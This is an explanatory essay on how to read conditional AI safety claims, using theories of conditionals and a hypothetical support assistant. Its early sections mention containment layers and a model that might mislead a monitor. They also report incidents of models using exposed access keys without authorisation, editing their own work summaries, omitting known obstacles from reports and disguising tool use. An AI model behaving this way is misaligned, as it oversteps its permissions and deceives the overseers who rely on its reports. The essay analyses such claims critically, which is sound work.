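# How to interpret conditional safety claims about AI systems

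## What a conditional safety claim says

A conditional safety claim states that an AI system will not behave in a specified way if specified conditions hold. Developers, evaluators and regulators all make such claims. An example is "if the model runs without internet access, it will not copy itself to an outside server". The "if" part is called the antecedent, and the part said to follow from it is called the consequent. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether such a claim is true, because one takes it to mean that the behaviour never occurs and the other that it hardly ever does.

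OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), for example, explains how the company contains its most capable models. OpenAI combines several layers of protection, including sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and monitoring of what a model does. It justifies this with a conditional claim: "If one layer fails, others help prevent harm, limit consequences, or alert us" so that staff can intervene.

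The sentence does not commit OpenAI to the claim that a single failure will not lead to harm. A layer can help to prevent harm that still happens, and because the three outcomes are joined by "or", an alert that arrives after the damage would be enough to make the sentence true. OpenAI relies on different layers for research, use by its own employees and release to the public, and the sentence could concern one of these stages or all of them. It mentions the failure of one layer, but a model that can slip out of a sandbox may also be able to mislead a monitor, and then two layers have failed together. Without a word like "always" or "usually", it is unclear how many exceptions the sentence allows. It is also unclear whether the sentence extends to attacks that nobody has tried. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment, which yields evidence about the attacks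 those models tried.

This blog post explains a design principle, and it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a contract. But people generally want to claim more than they can test, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges this. It states the aim of knowing how far one can trust a model "across every situation it might encounter", but says that OpenAI cannot put a model in every possible environment and so relies on proxies, meaning evaluations and observations in more constrained settings.

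### The five parts of a claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. It defines a safety case as a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a given context of operation". The paper sorts claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types. For finding out whether a claim is true, it is more useful to ask which system version, conditions and domain it covers, what behaviour it excludes, and how strong it is.

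The system version matters because a claim about one model does not carry over to the next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In a footnote, METR restricted both the report and its own review to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic controls its own versions, but many businesses build on a model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update it without notice. If that happens, the business has a claim about a system it no longer runs.

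The conditions are what the claim's "if" clause requires, such as particular permissions, safeguards or kinds of user. Good conditions are easy to check. For example, an engineer can inspect the network to see whether a training run follows OpenAI's rule that frontier training should run with no live internet access. "If people use the system responsibly" is not easy to check, and a developer can dismiss almost any counterexample to a claim with that condition by calling the use irresponsible.

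The claim needs to define the excluded behaviour just as precisely. "Harm" is hard to score, but two observers could usually agree on whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) had exposed sensitive data, which is one of the things OpenAI tests for in *How we measure alignment*. However, a claim that excludes only a precise list of known misbehaviours doesn't cover a new one until somebody notices it. For example, such a claim would initially have missed "calculator hacking", which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes as a model using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

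The domain of a claim is the set of situations that people take it to cover. Unlike the claim's conditions, which are written down, much of the domain usually goes unstated, and an assessment can miss part of it. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, left out an entire setting in which the company's models were used. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. It still raised its rating of the risk that its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said that the discovery made other unknown issues of this kind more likely.

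Words such as "never", "rarely" and "normally" express the strength of a conditional safety claim. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", and METR (2026) agreed in March with that rating for catastrophic outcomes. The phrase rules out "never" but gives no number. In August Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Nobody can tell from the words alone whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. These ratings are also for serious harm, and a model could often misbehave in small ways while the risk of serious harm stayed very low.

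The word "most" needs similar care. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that its two new models performed much like their predecessor "on most alignment evaluations". This means most evaluations, not most conversations, and a customer whose use resembles one of the remaining evaluations learns little from it. OpenAI also said that the new models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

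### A shop's support assistant

In a hypothetical case, a shop puts an AI assistant on its website to answer questions about orders. The vendor claims, "If it is deployed with read-only access to orders, it will not disclose one customer's data to another." Read-only access means the assistant can look up orders but cannot change them.

The condition and the excluded behaviour are fairly clear. The version, which the claim calls only "it", is presumably the release that the shop installed. The vendor has not stated the domain, which might be every conversation customers could have with the assistant or only typical ones. The strength is also unclear, because "will not" has no qualifier.

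Now the facts. Ordinary requests make up 99.9% of use and never cause disclosure. The other 0.1% are conversations about merged accounts, where two customers have combined their accounts into one, and these cause disclosure 1 time in 100. The overall rate is therefore

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 conversations.

If the shop's customers hold a million conversations a year, about a thousand concern merged accounts and about ten end with one customer seeing another's data. A certain kind of request, worded to mislead the assistant, would also cause disclosure, but no one has ever made one. No real vendor knows this much about its product, but assuming these facts means that any remaining disagreement is about what the claim means.

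### Guarantees, regularities and generalisations with exceptions

A guarantee excludes every exception in a stated domain, so a single confirmed counterexample refutes it. But the counterexample establishes almost nothing about how often exceptions occur. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that when OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misaligned behaviour, it warned that individual instances do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. In one incident, a model found exposed access keys and used them without authorisation. In another, OpenAI counted 27 instances of a model editing the summaries from which it continued its work. Calculating a rate would also require the number of occasions on which the model could have done so.

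A regularity is a pattern that holds in all or nearly all observed cases, whatever the reason. METR relied on one in its March review, writing that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR also suspected that there might be similar behaviours that nobody had yet detected. The two remarks are consistent because a clean record covers only observed cases.

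A claim about untested cases needs the support of a lawlike regularity, meaning one that would continue to hold under a range of changes. Whether the shop has one depends on why ordinary requests never cause disclosure. The figures don't show why, because they would look the same under different explanations. Perhaps the assistant always searches by the logged-in customer's number, in which case the pattern should hold for new customers, new products and unfamiliar phrasing. Or perhaps customers have so far asked only about recent orders, which the assistant happens to handle well, and the pattern will end when they start asking about old ones.

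An exception-tolerant claim is a generalisation that counts as true even though some cases go against it. "This bus stops at the hospital" is true even if a driver once went past during roadworks. Such a claim differs from a statement about rates because the exception is excused by the abnormal circumstances, not by its rarity. If a driver skipped the hospital on one ordinary day in fifty, passengers would have reason to complain, even though the bus would still stop there 98% of the time.

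In everyday use, "guarantee" can also mean a promise that someone takes responsibility for, but here, unless noted otherwise, it means a claim with no exceptions. Either kind of guarantee can exist without the other. The shop could promise to compensate every customer whose data leaks while expecting about ten leaks a year. A mathematician could prove that some component never fails without owing anyone anything if the proof turned out to contain an error.

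Safety documents mix claims about how a system behaves with promises about what its developer will do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. This is a conditional statement about safety, but it describes what OpenAI will do, not how any model behaves. A developer can revise its promises, and by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer can also withdraw a claim about a system's behaviour, but that doesn't change whether the claim was true.

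### Edge cases and distribution shift

An edge case is a rare or extreme situation inside the stated conditions. Conversations about merged accounts and the crafted request are both edge cases for the support assistant. In both, the assistant has read-only access to orders, as the antecedent requires, so the claim applies. If the shop had instead given the assistant permission to change orders and a disclosure had followed, the antecedent would be false and the disclosure would not count against the claim.

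A failure in a rare edge case refutes a guarantee as completely as a common failure does, but it is harder to find. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. The company does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million samples.

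Distribution shift is a change between testing and use in how often different situations occur, including the appearance of new ones. It can change the overall failure rate even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the shop buys a competitor and combines the two customer lists, so that merged accounts come up in 5% of conversations instead of 0.1%. The assistant still fails in 1 out of 100 of these conversations, but the overall failure rate is now 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the old rate. OpenAI lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts as reasons why past traffic may not match future use.

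New situations are worse because there is no old failure rate to multiply. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, when some staff began to use it, failed in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new evaluations. The shop might face a similar problem if it added a feature that lets a family share one login. The old figures don't measure how the assistant would respond to a daughter who asks about her father's order. The vendor's condition still holds, since access is still read-only, but the vendor never stated the claim's domain, so we can't tell whether the claim covers her request.

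### One set of facts, three verdicts

With the original figures, before any shift, the vendor's sentence comes out differently on each of three readings.

| Reading | What the vendor asserts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | With read-only access, no conversation leads to disclosure | False: 1 in 100 conversations about merged accounts does |
| Statement about a rate | With read-only access, disclosure is rare | True: it happens in 1 in 100,000 conversations |
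| Generalisation about normal use | With read-only access, the assistant normally keeps customers' data apart | Plausible: ordinary requests never cause disclosure |

The middle verdict depends on counting 1 in 100,000 as rare, which most shops would accept. But that rate is an average over all customers. Someone with a merged account has a 1 in 100 chance in each conversation about that account, and would have good reason to feel misled by the word "rare".

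The last verdict is only "plausible" because it depends on what "normal" excludes. Merged accounts are uncommon, but the shop offers them, so a customer who has one isn't doing anything odd. If the vendor counts them as normal use, the generalisation has to accommodate a failure under conditions it covers. If the vendor instead calls anything that causes a disclosure abnormal, the claim can never be false, and a buyer learns nothing from it.

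Merged accounts are enough to refute the guarantee, so these verdicts have not depended on the crafted request. Suppose the vendor fixes the problem with merged accounts. The assistant then no longer discloses anything in the conversations customers actually have, and a guarantee about those conversations is true as long as nobody makes the crafted request. But a guarantee about every conversation customers could have is still false, because one of them could make that request. Which guarantee the vendor has given depends on whether an "if" sentence covers situations that are possible but have never occurred, and theories of conditionals disagree about this.

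## How theories of conditionals decide whether the claim is true

Philosophers and linguists disagree about what makes an "if" sentence true, and their theories differ on whether the vendor's claim about the support assistant is true. The claim is "if A, then C", where A is "the shop runs the assistant with read-only access" and C is "the assistant discloses no customer's data to another customer". The vendor named no period, so we assume the claim covers a year.

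### A shop that never installs the assistant

The simplest theory treats the claim as a material conditional, written A ⊃ C, which is false if A is true and C is false, and true otherwise. At the original shop, A is true and about ten conversations a year end in disclosure, so the claim is false. At a shop that never installs the assistant, A is false, so the claim is automatically true, but so is "if the shop installs the assistant, the assistant will email everyone's order history to everyone else."

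In *Conditionals*, Mellor and Bradley (2020) object that conditionals read this way do not help people make decisions. Suppose a shop owner decides not to install the assistant. The material reading makes both "if I install it, nothing will leak" and "if I install it, something will leak" true, so she cannot use them to tell whether she decided correctly.

Alan Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* lists David Lewis, Frank Jackson and Timothy Williamson as defenders of the material reading, but only for indicative conditionals. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is indicative, and it is true because we know that somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would happen in a supposed case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that it is false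 as far as we know, because Oswald seems to have acted alone.

A conditional with "will", like the vendor's, can be read either way. Mellor and Bradley imagine Anna, who is too ill to finish a marathon but wouldn't start one unless she was fit. "If Anna does run, she will finish" is true because her running would show that she was fit, but "If Anna were to run, she would finish" is false because she is too ill.

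The same can happen with software. Suppose a shop will install the assistant only if a thorough audit finds no leaks. Someone who has heard about the audit can say "if that shop installs it, it won't disclose anything" while knowing nothing about the assistant. The owner can't rely on that sentence when deciding whether to skip the audit, because only the audit made it believable. She needs to know what the assistant would do if she installed it.

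A buyer needs an answer to the "would" question, so theories of counterfactuals are the relevant ones, even though the vendor wrote "will". The difference in grammar doesn't rule this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguists suspect that "will" and "would" come from the same underlying word, and Fabrizio Cariani and Paolo Santorio defend a theory of "will" that closely resembles the most popular theory of counterfactuals.

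### Every situation, or only the closest

On the strict theory, "if A, then C" is true if C holds in every accessible situation in which A holds. A situation is accessible if it counts as possible in the relevant sense, so the accessible situations are in effect the claim's domain. The strict conditional is written □(A ⊃ C), where □ means "in every accessible situation".

Under the strict theory, the vendor's claim is a guarantee, and the crafted request refutes it if the domain includes every conversation that customers could have. The theory has no rule for choosing the domain.

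Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that we evaluate a conditional by looking at just one situation. A selection function f takes the actual world w and the antecedent A and picks out the situation most like w in which A is true. The conditional, written A > C, is true at w if the consequent C is true at f(A, w).

Suppose a customer with a merged account types a question about her order but closes the window before sending it. Would the assistant have shown her someone else's data if she had sent it? Stalnaker's function selects one situation in which she sends the question. The assistant either discloses the data in that situation or doesn't, so either "it would have disclosed" or "it would not have disclosed" is true. But we know only that the chance of disclosure was 1 in 100, and nothing about the customer or the assistant favours one selection over another. Stalnaker later let the selection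 be arbitrary and counted a conditional as true only if it was true on every acceptable selection. Each answer is true on some acceptable selections and false on others, so both are indeterminate.

In 1973, David Lewis proposed a theory that allows several situations to be equally close to the actual world. On this theory, A □→ C is true at w if some situation in which A and C are both true is closer to w than any situation in which A is true and C is false. It is also trivially true if A is impossible. Usually this means that C holds in all the closest situations in which A holds. Lewis's definition is more complicated because there may be no closest situation in which A holds. For example, if A is "I am over seven feet tall", then for any height that makes A true, there is a slightly smaller one that also makes it true and is closer to my actual height.

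For the unsent question, situations with and without disclosure seem equally close, so "it would have disclosed" and "it would not have disclosed" are both false on Lewis's theory.

On Lewis's theory, a safety claim can be true even if some situations would cause a leak, as long as nobody is likely to bring them about. Suppose a second shop, which has never merged accounts, is thinking of installing the assistant. In the closest situations where it does, the same customers ask the same sorts of question as before. Nobody merges accounts or sends the crafted request, so nothing leaks, and the vendor's claim about this shop is true. The claim would be false if a fraudster had already written the crafted request and was waiting for the shop to install the assistant. The software is identical in both cases, so on Lewis's theory the claim is partly about the people who will use it.

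It therefore matters how we measure closeness. Lewis at first relied on our ordinary sense of overall resemblance, and Kit Fine objected to this in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world devastated by war, so overall resemblance gives the wrong answer. It would also make any hazard that nobody has yet triggered look harmless. By that measure, if the fraudster had sent his request, the server would have happened to crash before it could reply, because that situation is the most like the actual one.

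Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what makes a world close to the actual one. The most important criterion is avoiding large violations of the laws of nature. The second is matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is avoiding small violations of law. An approximate match counts for little or nothing. A convenient short circuit requires an extra small violation and gains only an approximate match, so worlds that contain one are no longer the closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases that this ranking gets wrong, and some philosophers doubt that any ranking will work.

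### Adding a condition to the claim

At the second shop, "if A, then C" (A □→ C) is true on Lewis's theory, because the closest situations in which the shop installs the assistant contain no merged accounts. If M stands for "the shop merges customers' accounts", then (A ∧ M) □→ C is the longer claim "if the shop installs the assistant and merges accounts, nothing leaks". The closest situations in which both conditions hold are ones where the shop has changed its policy. With a thousand conversations a year about merged accounts, something would almost certainly leak, so the longer claim is false.

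A further condition can reverse the verdict again. If the shop installed the assistant, merged accounts and had staff check every reply about the merged accounts, perhaps nothing would leak. Philosophers call a series of conditionals like this a Sobel sequence, after Howard Sobel.

The inference from "if A, then C" to "if A and M, then C" is called strengthening the antecedent. It is valid on the strict theory. If no accessible situation in which the shop installs the assistant contains a leak, then no accessible situation in which it installs the assistant and merges accounts contains one. The inference is invalid on Lewis's theory, so a shop that relies on a true claim when it buys the assistant can't assume that the claim will still hold after the shop changes how it does business.

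Chains of conditionals can fail for the same reason. Take "if the second shop merged accounts, it would be running the assistant with read-only access", which is true because the shop would never give any other access, and "if it ran the assistant with read-only access, nothing would leak". On Lewis's theory, both can be true while "if the shop merged accounts, nothing would leak" is false. Anyone who argues for a system's safety by chaining conditionals has to check that they all hold under the same circumstances.

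Strict theorists reply that the order of the sentences matters. A vendor's representative might say, "If you install it, nothing will leak," and the shop's engineer could sensibly answer, "But if we install it and merge accounts, something will." If the engineer spoke first, it would be odd for the representative to answer, "Still, if you install it, nothing will leak." On Lewis's theory both sentences are true in either order, so something else has to explain why the second exchange sounds wrong.

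Kai von Fintel (2001) and Anthony Gillies (2007) say that the domain changes during the conversation. On their account, people who use a counterfactual take for granted that its antecedent is true in at least one accessible situation. When the representative speaks first, none of the accessible situations contains merged accounts, and the claim is true. The engineer's sentence then requires everyone to add some that do. If the representative repeats the claim after that, it also covers the added situations and is false. Strengthening the antecedent remains valid as long as the domain stays the same.

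It is hard to say which situations people add. Some strict theorists say the most similar ones, which raises the problem of measuring similarity again. Moss (2012), in *On the Pragmatics of Counterfactuals*, keeps the Stalnaker–Lewis semantics and explains the odd exchange by a rule about what people may assert. On this view, the representative's repeated claim can still be true, but he shouldn't make it after the engineer has raised a possibility he can't rule out. Sennet and Fisher (2026) side with Lewis and Moss and offer counterexamples to von Fintel's theory.

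In practice, both camps advise the representative to stop making the unqualified claim once somebody has mentioned merged accounts. A printed data sheet is harder to judge, because its wording can't change when a reader thinks of merged accounts. A retailer that merges accounts every day will consider different situations when reading the claim than one that has never heard of merging. The vendor can avoid the problem by adding "in shops that don't merge accounts" to the claim.

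### A good result that was only luck

Lewis assumed that every world is closer to itself than any other world is, an assumption called strong centering. So if A is true, the actual world is the closest world in which A is true, and it alone determines whether A □→ C is true. The awkward consequence is that A □→ C is true whenever A and C are both true.

Suppose a much worse assistant leaks in half of all conversations about merged accounts. Two shops each try it for a day, and each has exactly one such conversation. The assistant discloses a stranger's address at the first shop but not at the second. On both Lewis's theory and the material conditional, "if the shop tries the assistant for a day, nothing will leak" was false at the first shop and true at the second, although the software and the risk were the same. On the strict theory, the claim was false at both shops, provided that the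 accessible situations include the ways the conversations could have gone.

Mellor and Bradley accept that a conditional is true whenever both its parts are true, even if the parts have nothing to do with each other. Their example is "if London is large, water is wet". They think it is true but sounds odd, because saying it suggests that London's size makes water wet. In the lucky shop case, they would presumably say that the vendor's claim was true but unjustified.

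This view has some merit, since a person who says "your lottery ticket will lose" is right if it loses, however little they knew. But if a conditional can be true by luck, the shop learns very little about the next day from finding that it was true of one day's trial.

### "If" as a way of choosing which cases to count

The linguist Angelika Kratzer argues that "if", rather than connecting two complete claims, narrows down the cases covered by another word in the sentence, such as "always", "usually" or "must". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* cites her 2012 work as an example of treating "if" and "would" as separate devices.

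The material conditional and Kratzer's account can differ on whether a claim with "usually" is true. Suppose a vendor has records of 1,000 conversations. The assistant had full access to customer accounts in 900 of them and read-only access in the other 100, of which 60 led to a leak. The vendor claims that "usually, if a conversation is read-only, nothing leaks". If "if" were the material conditional, "read-only ⊃ no leak" would have to be true of most of the 1,000 conversations. It is true of 940, namely the 900 that weren't read-only and the 40 that were and didn't leak, so the claim would be true, which is absurd. On Kratzer's account, only the 100 read-only conversations count. Nothing leaked in 40 of them, so the claim is false.

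We can write this as Q[A][C], where Q is the quantifier. "Always" requires C to hold in every A-case, and "usually" requires it to hold in most of them. For the original support assistant's conversations, the claim is false with "always" and true with "usually".

The vendor's sentence contains no word like "must" or "might", so on Kratzer's account listeners have to supply one. She treats such conditionals as containing a silent "must", which makes the claim cover every situation in some set. Context determines the set by settling which facts to hold fixed and which to give up if necessary. The vendor's customers can therefore still disagree about which situations the claim covers, but Kratzer's theory explains how two people can attach different strengths to the same "if".

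In the 1960s and 1970s, Ernest Adams went further and stopped assessing conditionals as true or false. He held that an indicative conditional is assertable to the degree that its consequent is probable given its antecedent, written P(C | A). For counterfactuals, he used the value the speaker would have given P(C | A) before learning that A was false. For one conversation picked at random, the probability of no disclosure is 0.99999, so "if a customer asks something, nothing will leak" is highly assertable. For a conversation about a merged account, the probability is 0.99. For a whole year of a million conversations, it is about 0.00005, or 1 in 22,000, if conversations are independent, so someone who says "if we run it for a year, nothing will leak" is almost certain to be wrong.

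Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, defends the same approach for "would" conditionals. She argues that they express a judgement about the consequent on the supposition that the antecedent holds, rather than stating facts. This suits conditionals we are unsure about, which include most safety claims. But if Adams is right, a conditional safety claim is neither true nor false, so it fails Lee and colleagues' definition of a claim. Mellor and Bradley object that if conditionals are never true, their truth can't explain why actions based on them succeed.

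### Hájek's argument that most counterfactuals are false

Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that most of the counterfactuals people use every day are false. Suppose a coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails. Hájek says it isn't true that the coin would land heads if you tossed it, because saying how it would land denies that the toss is a matter of chance. His slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". According to quantum mechanics, nearly everything involves some chance. If you jumped, you would almost certainly come down, but there is a minute chance that you wouldn't, so on Hájek's view "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false.

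Hájek also argues from the word "might". If you tossed the coin, it might land tails, and it sounds contradictory to add that it would land heads. Since the "might" sentence is true, he concludes that the "would" sentence is false. A vendor runs into the same conflict if it writes in its brochure that the assistant "would never disclose another customer's data" and in the small print that the assistant might.

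This argument is harder to dismiss for language models than for jumping, where nobody worries about failing to come down. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The standard formula never gives a probability of exactly zero. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens or always takes the most likely one, nearly any text has some positive probability, including the command that would look up a stranger's order.

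So even an ordinary request could in principle lead to disclosure. The chance might be 1 in 10³⁰, far too small to have affected the shop's figures, in which ordinary requests never cause a leak. For Hájek any chance above zero is enough. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* he proposes that A □→ C is true only if

ch(C | A) = 1,

where ch(C | A) is the objective chance of C given A, measured shortly before the time that A is about. On this view "if a customer asked about her order, the assistant would not disclose anyone else's" is false.

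The argument can still apply even though computers usually produce their "random" numbers by a fixed calculation. Hájek is willing to speak of chances even in a deterministic world, because an ordinary antecedent leaves out details that affect the outcome. For example, "If a customer asked about her order" does not specify the number the calculation starts from.

The shop could remove the risk from sampling by setting its database to block access to a stranger's record, whatever query the model sends. That would be a real improvement, but hardware sometimes fails, so Hájek would still count the claim as false. His test is a poor guide for a buyer because it counts the claim as false for careless and careful products alike.

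Hájek offers a better way to compare counterfactuals. He accepts those that state a probability, such as "if a customer asked about a merged account, there would be a 99% chance of no disclosure". He also says a false counterfactual can be approximately true when the chance is close to 1, just as "France is hexagonal" is approximately true. Accepting Hájek's conclusion would make little difference to a vendor who knows the chance, because the vendor can state it. Not knowing the chance is a problem whichever theory is right.

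### Is a very high chance enough?

Hannes Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, also bases truth on chance but sets a lower standard. He holds that A □→ C is true if ch(C | A) is very high. "If the match were struck, it would light" can then be true even if there is a small chance that it wouldn't light. On this view, many everyday counterfactuals are true or approximately true, as most people think.

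As Hájek points out, Leitgeb lets context determine how high a chance must be to count as "very high". Suppose the threshold for the shop is 0.9999. Then "this conversation will not disclose anything" is true of a conversation picked at random, which has a 0.99999 chance of ending without disclosure. It is false of a conversation that we know to be about a merged account, where the chance is only 0.99.

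But small chances add up. Suppose the shop is about to hold 100,000 conversations and doesn't know which of them will be about merged accounts. The vendor can truly say of each one that it will not disclose anything. If the conversations are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63,

or about 63%.

| Number of conversations | Chance of at least one disclosure |
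|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

So 100,000 true claims, one for each conversation, do not make the claim about all of them true. This breaks the rule of agglomeration, which says that if A □→ B and A □→ C are both true, then A □→ (B ∧ C) is true. The rule seems hard to deny. If nothing would leak in the morning and nothing would leak in the afternoon, then surely nothing would leak all day.

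With a million conversations, the chance of at least one disclosure is 0.99995, which is also above the 0.9999 threshold. It is therefore true of each conversation that it would contain no disclosure, and also true that at least one would contain a disclosure. Hájek makes the same point with a biased coin tossed 100 million times, and he notes that raising the threshold doesn't help, because a longer series of tosses will always bring the problem back. He keeps agglomeration and rejects the idea that a high chance is enough to make a conditional true. Alexander Kocurek (2022) has proposed a theory that keeps agglomeration without requiring a chance of exactly 1.

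Leitgeb's theory also gives up centering. This solves the problem of the lucky shop, since a good result no longer makes a conditional true when its chance was only one half. But a conditional can now be true even when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false. After a customer's data had leaked, the vendor could say that "if that customer asked, nothing would leak" was still true because the chance of a leak was so small. A statistician might accept that defence, but the customer probably wouldn't.

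The high-chance reading can still be useful. On this reading, the truth of a claim about one conversation doesn't guarantee the truth of a claim about a year's conversations. A person deciding whether to ask the assistant a question can rely on the first claim, but the shop needs the second because it is responsible for all the conversations.

### Ignoring remote possibilities

Karen Lewis (2016) rejects Hájek's conclusion by appealing to context. She argues that when people say they would come down if they jumped, they are ignoring bizarre quantum events as irrelevant, and what they say is true. Hájek changes the context by bringing those events up.

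Critics of this reply raise a dilemma about the sentence "there would be some chance of a quantum event". If it is false in ordinary contexts, then ordinary contexts conflict with physics. If it is true, then apparently the event might happen, and "might" and "would" clash again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this dilemma as a problem for views of this kind.

The appeal to context seems reasonable for a chance of 1 in 10³⁰, because nobody who buys a support assistant is asking about odds that small. It is much less convincing for merged accounts, because the shop itself offers them. The vendor might prefer a context in which merged accounts are irrelevant, but the shop's privacy officer has a better case for counting them.

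Moss discusses a similar example in *Subjunctive Credences and Semantic Humility*. If you dropped a china plate, it would break, but there is a tiny chance that a gust of hot air would cushion its fall. If we apply the approach of her 2012 paper, mentioning the gust can make it improper to say that the plate would break, without making that statement false. The vendor's claim could likewise be true even when the vendor is not entitled to make it.

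If that is right, what makes the claim true? Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, answers that there are basic facts about what would happen, which nothing else explains and nobody can observe. There would be such a fact about the customer who never sent her question. Hájek rejects this idea in *Contra counterfactism*. Even if such facts exist, no test of the assistant could reveal them, so they would not help anyone decide whether to buy it.

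### Conditionals that are safe to infer with

Mellor and Bradley start from what people do with conditionals. To believe "if P, then Q", they say, is to be disposed to infer Q from P. The conditional is true if the inference is safe, meaning that it would not lead from a true belief in P to a false belief in Q. ("Safe" here describes an inference, and has nothing to do with whether the system is dangerous.)

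Suppose the shop believes the vendor's claim, installs the assistant and concludes that nothing will leak during the year. At the original shop this inference is almost certainly unsafe, because about ten conversations will end in a leak. The claim about the year is false. If the shop draws a similar conclusion about each conversation separately, it will be correct in about 99,999 of every 100,000 conversations.

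On this theory, a small chance of failure doesn't make a conditional false. Mellor (2018) argued in *Chances and Conditionals*, a talk replying to Hájek, that "chances do not falsify counterfactuals". Mellor and Bradley use the example of paying extra to fly first class. Bad weather might ground the plane, so you can't be certain that you would fly first class if you paid. But if you paid, you would either fly first class or not. So either "if you paid, you would fly first class" or "if you paid, you would not fly first class" is true, even if you never pay and never find out which.

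They would likewise say that if the unsent question had been sent, the assistant either would have disclosed something or would not have, and that we can be 99% confident it would not have. Most people would answer the same way. On Lewis's theory both claims are false, so we could not be 99% confident in either. But the more natural answer requires a fact about how a particular random draw would have gone, even though nobody made the draw. Hájek finds such facts mysterious and argues that if one existed, the draw would not have been a matter of chance.

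Separating truth from certainty also has a practical drawback. On Mellor and Bradley's theory, a conditional about a single conversation can be true because the random draw happened to go well. They recognise that people expect more, and say that we do not assert conditionals unless they are *reliably* safe, but they treat this as a rule of conversation rather than part of what makes a conditional true. The shop, however, is paying for reliability. In the airline example, paying extra leads to a first-class seat because of the airline's prices, the free seats and the laws that keep planes in the air, all of which stay the same whether or not you pay. To know that it can keep relying on the assistant, the shop would need to know which conditions play the same role for the assistant, and whether they would still hold when the customers and their questions change.

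## When a pattern of behaviour is lawlike

Ordinary requests to the shop's assistant have never led to a disclosure. Whether this will hold for next year's customers depends on what kind of pattern it is. Nelson Goodman drew the relevant distinction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to think that other pieces do, but learning that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think that the others are.

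Suppose that, by coincidence, every man in this room is a third son. That gives us no reason to think the postman would have been a third son if he had walked in. But "All copper conducts electricity" does support the conclusion that the postman's buttons would have conducted electricity if they had been made of copper. Goodman called generalisations like the one about copper lawlike, and ones like the one about the room accidental. Only lawlike generalisations support claims about cases that did not occur. The generalisations about copper and the room both fit every observed case, so we can't tell which is lawlike by counting cases.

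### "Grue" and "harmless until January"

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that instances alone are not enough to support a generalisation. The university course notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* define an object as grue if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. If we have observed a thousand green emeralds, all of them are therefore also grue. If instances were enough, these emeralds would support "all emeralds are grue" just as strongly as "all emeralds are green". But anyone who accepts that all emeralds are grue has to expect the next one to be blue, as the encyclopedia entry *Goodman, Nelson Henry* explains.

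The same problem arises for the assistant. Suppose it is 31 December, and a million ordinary conversations have ended without the assistant disclosing data. These conversations fit the hypothesis that the assistant is harmless in ordinary conversations. They also fit the hypothesis that it is harmless until midnight and will then start disclosing data. Another million such conversations before midnight would still fit both.

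The second hypothesis is less far-fetched for software than for emeralds. Programs can read the date, and some stop working on the day a licence or security certificate expires. An engineer can test the hypothesis by setting the clock on a test machine to January, but this eliminates only one rival. "Harmless until the shop has 100,000 customers" and "harmless to customers who write in English" might still fit all the tests, and there are always more hypotheses like these than anyone can test.

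Goodman proposed that we prefer words that people have often used in successful predictions, such as "green". He called such words entrenched. Critics object that a word's history seems too accidental to justify a prediction. Goodman's proposal is also little help with a new AI model, because nobody has a history of successful predictions about that model.

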